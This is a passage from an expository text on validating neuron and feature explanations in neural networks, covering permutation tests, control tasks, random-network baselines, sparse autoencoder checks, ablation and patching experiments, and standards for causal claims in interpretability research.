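Real words are not independent. CLIP scores "boat", "ship" and "vessel" similarly, so trying all three is only slightly more likely to produce a high correlation by chance than trying one. If the 20,000 words behaved like 500 independent ones, the typical best correlation with noise would fall to about 0.09.

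Dependence between images, by contrast, raises the best match expected by chance. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images belong to only 1,000 classes. If a unit had an arbitrary activation for each class, and the words' scores also depended only on class, the images would provide 1,000 independent comparisons rather than 50,000, and the best match would again be about 0.13.

The calculation also fails for units that rarely respond. Suppose a unit responds to only one of 1,000 images, and each of 20,000 words applies to one random image. Each word has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching the unit, so about 20 words will correlate perfectly with it.

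A fitted direction can match a unit by chance even more easily than a chosen word can. If we use regression to predict pure noise from CLIP's 512-dimensional embeddings of 1,000 images, the predictions will correlate with the noise at about 0.72, because $R^2$ averages $512/999$. On new images the correlation would be about zero. A regression on CLIP's embeddings is therefore evidence about a unit only if we test it on images we didn't use to fit it.

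### A permutation test

We don't have to estimate how many independent words a list contains. A permutation test measures what chance can do with the actual words, images and activations:

1. Correlate the unit's activations with every word's scores and record the highest correlation.
2. Shuffle the activations among the images, leaving the word scores where they are.
3. Correlate the shuffled activations with every word and record the highest correlation again.
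4. Repeat the last two steps $B$ times, for example 999.

The p-value is then

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles whose best match is at least as high as the real one}}{B+1}$$

*PERMUTOOLS* (2024), which describes software for such tests, calls using the highest value "max correction". Each image keeps its scores for all the words, which preserves the dependence between those scores. If the images come in groups, such as ImageNet's classes, we should move whole groups of activations together.

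The usual alternative, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. This is too strict when the comparisons overlap. *Multiple testing* (2026) gives an example with ten hypotheses in which the permutation method detected two effects at the 10% level. Bonferroni detected none, because it raised the smallest p-value from 1/60 to 1/6.

We can test a whole layer by shuffling the images in the same way for every unit and recording the best match across all units and words. With 2,048 noise units, 20,000 independent words and 1,000 images, the best match would typically be about 0.17.

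A low p-value only shows that the unit's activations are related to at least one word's scores. The ski unit labelled "snow" would easily pass this test, because its match with CLIP's score for "snow" is not due to chance.

### The significance test in INVERT

INVERT, which chooses labels by their AUC on annotated images, includes a significance test. In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues compute a p-value for the hypothesis that the true AUC is 0.5, using the AUC's equivalence to the Mann-Whitney test statistic. For one unit in a vision transformer, a deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while all of INVERT's labels had p-values below 0.005.

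These p-values would be right if somebody had chosen the concept before looking at the activations, but INVERT chooses it by searching 1,000 ImageNet classes and 473 broader categories, which it can combine with AND, OR and NOT. For a noise unit, the best of the 1,000 classes alone would typically have an AUC of about 0.63, and its p-value would be below 0.005 more than 90% of the time. INVERT's labels often score much higher than 0.63, so this mainly affects borderline labels. Choosing the label on half of the images and testing it on the other half would solve the problem.

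INVERT also illustrates the bias that the Missing Labels Test detects. When Bykov and colleagues ran it without constraints, the labels with the highest AUC were usually single classes that covered very few images. Requiring labels to cover a minimum share of the images gives broader labels with lower AUCs.

Even when a match is clearly not due to chance, several words may fit about equally well. Yan and colleagues prove a limit on how far the chosen word can fall short of the best one on the list. If we measure similarity by accuracy, then with 95% confidence the shortfall is at most

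$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/0.05)}{2N}}$$

For 1,000 images and 20,000 words, this is 0.16. Accuracy also settled fastest in their simulations as they added images. But it fails both of the tests above, because it mostly counts images that neither contain the concept nor activate the unit. Wrong labels therefore get almost the same score as right ones, which makes the score's stability of little use.

Yan and colleagues also propose giving each unit a set of candidate labels instead of one. They resample the probing set many times and use the variation in the results to build a label set that contains the best concept with a chosen probability. A set such as "boat, harbour, water" is less convenient than a single label, but it identifies the rival labels to test next. The method doesn't correct mistakes in the concept scores.

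### Control tasks

Concept directions and linear translations need a different control, because training can find a pattern even if the network doesn't have the concept. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks for probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a property such as part of speech from a language model's activations. A control task assigns each word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

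For images, we could give each ImageNet class a random "yes" or "no" and train a probe to predict it. A ResNet-50's embedding has 2,048 numbers, so if it separates the 1,000 classes well, a linear probe can probably learn almost any assignment. High accuracy for "lives in trees" on new pictures of the same classes would then show very little, since the probe could have memorised which animals live in trees. A test on classes left out of the probe's training data is harder to pass by memorising. Accuracy on the random labels should fall to chance there, while a probe that had learned something general about tree-dwelling animals should still do better.

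Shuffling the labels image by image is a weaker control. It breaks the connection between class and label, so even a probe that memorises classes gets only about 50% accuracy on new images. The real probe therefore looks good by comparison, whether or not it memorised classes.

### Dead salmon and untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmons" to mean explanations that a method finds in a system known to lack the relevant mechanism, such as a network with random weights.

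The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network. The p-value formula is the same as for the permutation test, with randomised copies in place of shuffles. Twenty copies are enough for a p-value as low as 1/21, or 0.048.

The paper tried this with 100 random copies and three kinds of probe:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing. But no layer did significantly better than the random copies, although the gap grew in later layers.
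- **Parts of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.
- **Location.** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. In the small language model Pythia-160M, the input embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

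These results don't show that BERT's other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the input embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. A probe can therefore do better than guessing by using what was already in the input. Comparing it with probes on the random copies helps to separate out what training added.

### Features of random transformers

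Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A Llama model explained 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the explanations by fuzzing.

For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores still carried some information, since they fell close to chance in a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared. The gap between the trained and random versions was also wider for the smallest model.

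The features differed more than their scores. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while features in the trained model's later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, which fits the idea that these features are more abstract. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that sparse autoencoders find only what random networks contain.

Forum replies mostly accepted the result but disputed its importance. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argued that single-token features are the easiest to explain, since "activates on this token" predicts their activations almost perfectly. All three random-network features that the commenter checked in the paper's appendix were single-token features. Another reply quoted Anthropic's 2023 experiment with a random one-layer model, which also produced many single-token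 features but few others that made sense.

This explains how random networks can score well, but if a single-token feature and an abstract one can get the same score, the score isn't evidence of abstraction. A better comparison of trained and random networks would first match features by how many different tokens activate them.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, later randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They fixed some of its parts at random values, or kept its feature directions close to random starting points, and trained the rest on activations from ordinary language models. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Like the results from random projections in bottleneck models, this shows that good scores don't require meaningful directions.

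The restricted autoencoders still learned a good deal, so the comparison is less damaging than it first appears. In one version, each direction only had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it could turn by up to 37 degrees. The study's experiment with artificial data is stronger evidence, because the true features were known. When some features were much more common than others, three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

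*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* responds to the objection that the field needs better methods, not more statistics, by arguing that many of the proposed fixes, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical. It responds to the objection that explanations only have to be useful by arguing that a test of usefulness without a baseline can also produce spurious findings. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses, not test them.

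### When a label survives in an untrained network

Suppose we randomise an image classifier's weights, and one of its units still matches "blue" as well as the best unit in the trained network does. The label may still be correct, since a random filter can weight the blue channel more heavily than red and green, which makes its unit respond to blue. But we can't conclude that the trained network learned to detect blue, because it could have had such a unit before training.

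If an untrained unit matches "zebra" as well as the trained unit does, the label becomes doubtful. A random network is unlikely to recognise zebras, but it might respond to high-contrast stripes. Testing the trained unit on pictures of striped shirts and of zebras in silhouette could show whether it responds to more than stripes.

If a label stops matching a unit when we randomise the weights, the match depends on training, but the label may still be wrong. The ski unit would probably stop matching "snow" in a random network, because it matched "snow" only as a result of learning to recognise skis.

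The kind of randomisation also affects what we learn. Fresh random weights can differ in scale from trained ones, and Heap and colleagues found that random copies that kept the trained model's weight scale resembled the trained model more closely than its own starting weights did. Randomising only one block of layers tests what that block contributes. Rotating a layer's activations, as Bau and colleagues did with AlexNet, tests whether a concept belongs to a particular unit. Saved copies from different stages of training can show when a match with "boat" first appears, and whether that is before or after the match with "water".

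## Does the network use the concept it is said to contain?

A unit can match "boat" better than any other word, and do so only in the trained network, yet have no effect on the network's predictions. Suppose a layer has two units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and later layers take input only from $h_1$. If $h_2$ responds perfectly to boats, its label is correct, and a classifier fitted to the layer will detect boats from it. But changing the value of $h_2$ won't change the output. Training can leave such information in the layer because an earlier layer used it, or because it accompanies something else that the network uses.

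### Information that no longer reaches the output

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found this in a vision transformer that counts objects. They trained it on pictures of one to ten black squares and rectangles until it made no mistakes, even on test pictures. A vision transformer represents each tile of a picture as a list of numbers called a token. It adds one more token, the CLS token, and makes its prediction from that.

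They fitted linear classifiers to predict the total count from a single token's activations. In the final layers, classifiers using the tokens of tiles containing an object were over 90% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. They also ran the network on two pictures with different counts and copied a token's activations from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. In the final layers, copying the activations of an object's token did not change the predicted count.

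In the middle layers, the classifiers recovered the count only poorly from an object's token, but copying that token could change the prediction from 1 to 2, even though the object was present in both pictures. The classifiers recovered the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying that token changed the prediction only in the final layers.

The final-layer result partly follows from the network's design, because nothing in the object tokens can reach the output after the CLS token last reads from them. Still, a researcher who had only the classifiers' accuracy would have concluded that the final object tokens matter most. The middle-layer result is harder to interpret, since a linear classifier can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly, and copying a token replaces 768 numbers at once. When Huang and Chang copied a token from a three-object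 picture into a one-object picture, the prediction rose to 2 but never to 3. They checked 20 pairs of pictures on one network.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a less complete separation in a language model. They used a linear classifier to predict truth from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, and a sparse autoencoder to split those activations into features. Removing 16 features that mattered both to the classifier and to the model's own true-or-false answer changed 13.0% of answers. Removing 16 that mattered mainly to the classifier changed 6.1%, and removing random features changed 1.0%.

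The first group was bound to do well, because the researchers chose it partly for its influence on the answer. On statements they had not used to choose features, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. The features that mattered mainly to the classifier still had far more effect than random ones, so what we can read out of a network overlaps with what it uses.

### Three ways to test for use

Suppose a scene classifier has a unit labelled "boat", and we suspect that the network uses it to recognise harbours. If this is true, we should expect a different result from each of three kinds of test.

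| Test | What should change | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Set the unit to its usual value for pictures without boats | The harbour score falls for pictures with boats | Scores for pictures without boats |
| Copy the unit's value from a picture with a boat into a picture without one | The harbour score rises | The harbour score, if both pictures contain a boat or neither does |
| Remove the boat from the picture | The unit's activation and the harbour score fall | Both, after an irrelevant edit of the same size |

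The first test is often called ablation. Most researchers set the unit to zero, as Bau and colleagues did with their ski-resort units, but zero may not be a neutral value. Suppose the unit averages 8 for pictures with boats and 2 for otherwise similar pictures without them. Setting it to 2 removes the signal for boats, whereas 0 is a value the unit may never have taken, and using it also disturbs the network's processing of pictures without boats.

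Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such choices on one scale. If the unit's value is $a$ on an input and $a'$ on a matching input without the concept, then setting it to $v$ amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda=\frac{2v-(a+a')}{a-a'}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, and a dose of −1 gives it the value it would have without the concept. In the boat example, zeroing the unit is a dose of −1.67. If the unit averages 3 over all photographs, replacing its value with that average is a dose of −0.67. Two studies that both "remove" the unit may therefore change its value by quite different amounts.

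A drop in accuracy may also come from the disturbance itself, whatever the unit represented. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) tested this on whole blocks, the modules that make up a network's layers. Kousar and Zia replaced each block's output with its average, then repeated the experiment with the same changes shuffled among the channels. In the smallest MambaVision, an image classifier, shuffling made almost no difference to accuracy; the 90% interval for the average difference was −0.044 to 0.016 percentage points. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, the unshuffled replacement lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled one. Removing a block from MambaVision therefore gives little evidence of what that block computes. A similar control for a single unit would be to change other units in the layer by the same amount.

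Whether a unit seems important also depends on the outcome measured. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) recounts two earlier results that seem to conflict but can both be true. One study found that a unit's selectivity for a class doesn't predict its contribution to overall performance, and another found that a few units dominate the accuracy for particular classes. A label like "boat" predicts only an effect on accuracy for boats. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) accordingly reports accuracy separately for each of four categories after suppressing a model's most face-selective units.

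The second test, exchanging values, keeps the unit within its natural range. Let $N(x)$ be the network's output for picture $x$, and $N_{u\leftarrow v}(x)$ its output when we hold unit $u$ at $v$. If two pictures $x$ and $x'$ differ only in the boat, and this unit alone carries that difference, then

$$N_{u\leftarrow u(x')}(x)=N(x')$$

Real units rarely pass such a strict test, so researchers usually report how far the output moves towards $N(x')$, or how often the network gives the expected answer. The pictures must be well matched, because if the one with a boat also has more water, a unit that detects water will pass too.

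The third test, changing the picture, shows whether the network responds to boats, but not whether it does so through this unit. To find out, we can remove the boat and then restore the unit's original value. Suppose the harbour score is 0.80 with the boat, 0.40 without it, and 0.65 once the unit's value is restored. Restoring the unit then recovers 0.25 of the 0.40 lost by removing the boat. If it recovers nothing, the network recognises boats in some other way. Borsboom and colleagues require the concept to cause the score, which here is the unit's value. This test also requires that value to affect the output.

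### Why removing a unit may change nothing

A network can rely on a concept without needing any particular unit. Suppose two units both respond to boats, and the network's harbour score rises if either is active. Removing either unit alone doesn't change the score, so only removing both shows that the network uses the concept of boats.

Real networks have this kind of redundancy. When Kousar and Zia removed all of MambaVision's blocks of one type together, the damage was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the damage from removing each block alone. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit in a language model that separates function words such as "the" from content words. Removing the unit changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats, which is negligible, but removing the direction for this distinction from the layer's output increased the loss 148 times as much as removing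 a random direction. Testing the unit alone would have suggested that the model does not use the distinction. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches for such backups by removing one set of components and then checking which others have become more important.

Other components can also change in response to the removal, which researchers call self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this compensation is already at work before anyone removes anything. They measured how much various components contribute to a language model's true-or-false verdict as they weakened the main signal for it. For a component $r$, the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

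$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component partly cancels the main signal's effect in normal operation, and cancels less of it as that signal weakens. Suppose the main unit adds 10 to the score for the right answer and the component subtracts 4, giving 6. Removing the unit's signal also removes the component's −4, so the score falls by only 6, although the unit was contributing 10.

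The researchers tested 81 directions in four language models. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. The researchers had selected directions connected with words for truth and falsity, so these proportions don't describe networks in general. The relationship was also linear only within the normal range of activations. Still, the result makes it less plausible that all compensation comes from backup components that switch on after damage.

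A null result can also come from an insensitive test. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) guards against this by using sentences whose sentiment depends on one word. Deleting that word should move the output in a known direction. If it doesn't, we can't learn much about the internal features from the test. Likewise, before we conclude anything from removing the boat unit, we should check that removing the boat from the picture lowers the harbour score.

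### Testing the explanations of language-model neurons

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2's neurons by both observation and intervention. For the observational test, the researchers sampled 300 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. Only 64% of the phrases that fitted an explanation activated its neuron, and 50% of the phrases that activated a neuron fitted its explanation. For example, one neuron was said to respond to days of the week, but it did not respond to a sentence about Thursday and did respond to one about Philadelphia.

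The intervention used tasks that GPT-2 performs perfectly and that depend on the concept. For example, if neurons represent years, the model should answer 2001 when we run it on "The year after 2023 is" and give those neurons the values they take for the year 2000. Other tasks involved converting units, changing verb tenses and naming capitals.

The researchers exchanged values in groups of neurons of various sizes, choosing the neurons in three ways. The neurons that GPT-4's explanations linked most confidently to the concept had no more effect than random ones, except on numbers, where they had somewhat more. Neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words had much larger effects. In the first layer, the top 20% of these accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect. The researchers found no task in which exchanging a single neuron's value changed the model's behaviour.

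The model could spread a concept over hundreds of neurons, so the failure of single neurons is not strong evidence against the explanations. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence against them, because groups of the same size did have an effect when the researchers chose them by correlation. But that method had an advantage, because it used activations on the test inputs themselves.

Later work has focused on describing what a unit does to the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that responds to text about business and competition but makes the model write about war when amplified. Together, the descriptions of its input and output suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

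To test a description against the output, researchers amplify the feature and have the model generate text, then do the same with two other features. A language model must then identify which text matches the description. Descriptions based on the inputs that activate a feature usually did worse on this test than descriptions based on the feature's effects, but they were better at predicting what activates it. The differences were often large, reaching 15% to 30%, and combining the two kinds of description generally worked best. This fits the low correlation that Li and colleagues found between how readable a concept is and how much it affects the output.

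*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that in two Gemma-2 models, features whose inputs are easy to characterise are typical of early layers, while features with a clear effect on the output appear in later layers.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, give each description four separate scores. Three concern what activates the feature. The fourth, faithfulness, multiplies the feature's activation by various factors and records the share of the model's outputs that contain the concept. If $R_0$ is this share with the feature set to zero and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share for any factor, then

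$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\max(R_{\max}-R_0,\,0)}{1-R_0}$$

If the concept appears in 10% of outputs with the feature at zero and in 40% at best, faithfulness is 0.33.

The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) describes output-based tests as the most rigorous kind. They go beyond matching, but amplifying a feature only shows what it can make a model write, not what the model relies on for ordinary inputs. A feature that produces text about war when amplified tenfold could contribute almost nothing at its usual strength. Gur-Arieh and colleagues and Puri and colleagues also both used GPT-4o mini to judge the outputs, so if GPT-4o mini misuses "sarcasm", it could still confirm a wrong label.

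### Hide and Seek

We can also measure use without opening the network. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, hide a concept in photographs and measure how much the target network's output changes. To find out whether a classifier uses smiles to predict that a face is male, their method works as follows:

1. SigLIP turns "a photo of a person smiling" into a text embedding. The method subtracts the average text embedding and reduces the overlap with the other concepts on the list.
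2. It selects the 50 photographs whose SigLIP embeddings are closest to the result.
3. SigLIP compares each photograph's tiles with the concept. The method marks those more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, usually about 7% of them.
4. It hides the marked tiles in several ways, such as blurring or blacking them out. It keeps the version whose SigLIP embedding has moved most directly away from the concept.
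5. It subtracts the target's output for the masked photograph from its output for the original.

The concept's overall attribution is the average difference divided by its standard deviation, so inconsistent effects count for less.

Tokas and colleagues compared these attributions with what they call ground truth, using faces from CelebA and everyday scenes from COCO-Stuff. They also tested two older methods, TCAV and a post-hoc concept bottleneck model. TCAV measures how sensitive the output is to a small step along a concept direction inside the network. The bottleneck model is trained to imitate the target network, and its final weights serve as attributions. The table gives rank correlations with this ground truth for three target networks on each dataset. For the bottleneck model, it shows the best of three versions.

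| Dataset and target | Hide and Seek | TCAV | Post-hoc bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 0.615 | 0.319 | 0.208 |
| CelebA, ViT | 0.507 | 0.213 | 0.197 |
| CelebA, ConvNeXt | 0.421 | 0.192 | 0.291 |
| COCO-Stuff, ResNet-18 | 0.315 | 0.030 | 0.168 |
| COCO-Stuff, ViT | 0.342 | 0.085 | 0.211 |
| COCO-Stuff, ConvNeXt | 0.257 | 0.117 | 0.214 |

Hide and Seek agrees best every time, though its lead on the last row is small and its correlations on COCO-Stuff are modest.

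The change in output comes from the target alone, which is an advantage over matching. But SigLIP selects the photographs, locates the concept and checks whether the mask has hidden it. If SigLIP's "boat" includes water, the method will hide water and report that the target relies on boats. That check won't catch the error, because hiding the water also moves SigLIP's embedding away from "boat".

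The correlations changed substantially when Tokas and colleagues replaced the reference model. With CelebA and the same ResNet-18, the best correlation was 0.633 for SigLIP, 0.573 for a model called Perception, 0.409 for CLIP and 0.354 for a version of OpenCLIP. On COCO-Stuff, CLIP had the highest correlation, at 0.331. The target was the same in every comparison, so the differences must come from how the reference models select and locate concepts.

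The ground truth depends partly on other models. For CelebA, the researchers used existing outlines of facial features. For COCO-Stuff, Grounding DINO found the objects, and a segmentation model outlined them. Tokas and colleagues also used SigLIP to check a version of Broden's labels. They inspected the concepts for which SigLIP disagreed most with the labels, found many of the labels wrong, and dropped 27 of 170 concepts. This check would have missed wrong labels that SigLIP agreed with.

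Tokas and colleagues also acknowledge that their ground truth resembles their method. To compute it, they blacked out the outlined concept in 100 photographs and again measured the change in output. A network may react to a black patch because it looks strange or covers a lot of the picture, and both procedures would count that reaction as reliance on the concept. Hiding a patch of the same size elsewhere in the picture would help separate that reaction from actual reliance, much as Kousar and Zia's shuffled changes do inside a network.

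The researchers instead added an experiment that doesn't use masks as ground truth. They put a coloured block, with a different colour for each class, into 0% to 100% of the training pictures, in steps of 10%, and trained a separate classifier at each level. The more often the block appeared, the more the classifiers relied on it and the worse they did on pictures without it. As this reliance grows, a good method should give ordinary concepts less weight. Hide and Seek's average attribution did fall, with a correlation of 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff. TCAV's correlations were 0.27 and −0.42, and every version of the bottleneck model had a negative correlation on at least one dataset.

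This experiment answers part of the concern because it controls what the classifiers can rely on. But it averages over all concepts, so it can't show that the method weights any one of them correctly. Even a method that hid random patches might pass, since changes outside the block won't affect a classifier that relies only on the block. A better test would tie a nameable object, such as a hat, to one class and check whether the method ranks "hat" highest.

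In nine of ten captioning models, hiding the image tiles that contained a tie made the captions less male-centred. Those tiles also contained a collar and part of a shirt, so the models may be responding to those as well. Hiding tiles can't test concepts without a location, such as lighting, or show which unit carries a concept.

### What an intervention allows us to claim

Several papers from 2026 argue that researchers draw causal conclusions too freely from experiments like these. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want authors to state their identification assumptions (the conditions under which a result supports a causal claim), test at least one, and explain how their conclusions would change if it were false. For the boat unit, one assumption is that removing it removes all the network's information about boats. Another is that removing it doesn't activate a normally unused route through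 the network.

Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found no section devoted to these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. An audit of 30 papers also found none, but its coders had only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could hardly have found a section in the main text. Lin and Liu say that one of their examples, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, assumed without comment that single neurons are the right units. This is only partly fair, because that study also tested groups of neurons and discussed whether single neurons are the right level. Lin and Liu accept that a required section could become boilerplate and suggest that reviewers look for real tests.

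Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in another paper called *Position*, focus on wording. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions:

- **Association:** does the unit's activation go with boats?
- **Intervention:** does changing the unit change the harbour score, on average, for the pictures we tested?
- **Counterfactual:** for this particular picture, would the network have answered differently if the unit had been inactive?

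Evidence at one level doesn't settle questions at the next. Joshi and colleagues place automatic explanations at the first level, because the usual evidence for them is that they predict activations. They place experiments that remove components at the second. Even a successful intervention doesn't show that a component is *the* mechanism for a behaviour, or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of input.

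Some researchers prefer to judge a method by whether it works on a measurable task. Joshi and colleagues see this as compatible with their proposal, but argue that we can't predict from success on one task when the method will keep working. For example, a "boat" unit that helps us correct a classifier's mistakes on lakes may be useless for boats in dry dock.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call for different experiments. They distinguish causal relevance, which means that changing a component changes the behaviour, from causal role, which is what the component does. They cite zebra finches, which stop singing properly when one brain region is suddenly silenced but recover their song after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing impaired the song partly by disrupting other circuits that receive signals from the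 region. A strong effect can therefore make a component's role look larger than it is, and compensation by other components can hide a role that exists.

Hu and colleagues recommend identifying a component's role by stating what it is supposed to compute and predicting which quantities should change and which shouldn't. Bau and colleagues' ski-resort experiment showed that units were relevant to the network's output, but not what role they played. A more specific test would copy the value of the unit labelled "snow" from a picture of a snowy field into a picture of a bare slope. If the unit detects snow, the ski-resort score should rise, and copying the value from a picture of a ski shop without snow should have little effect. If copying from the ski shop raises the score just as much, the network uses the unit, but as a detector of skis.
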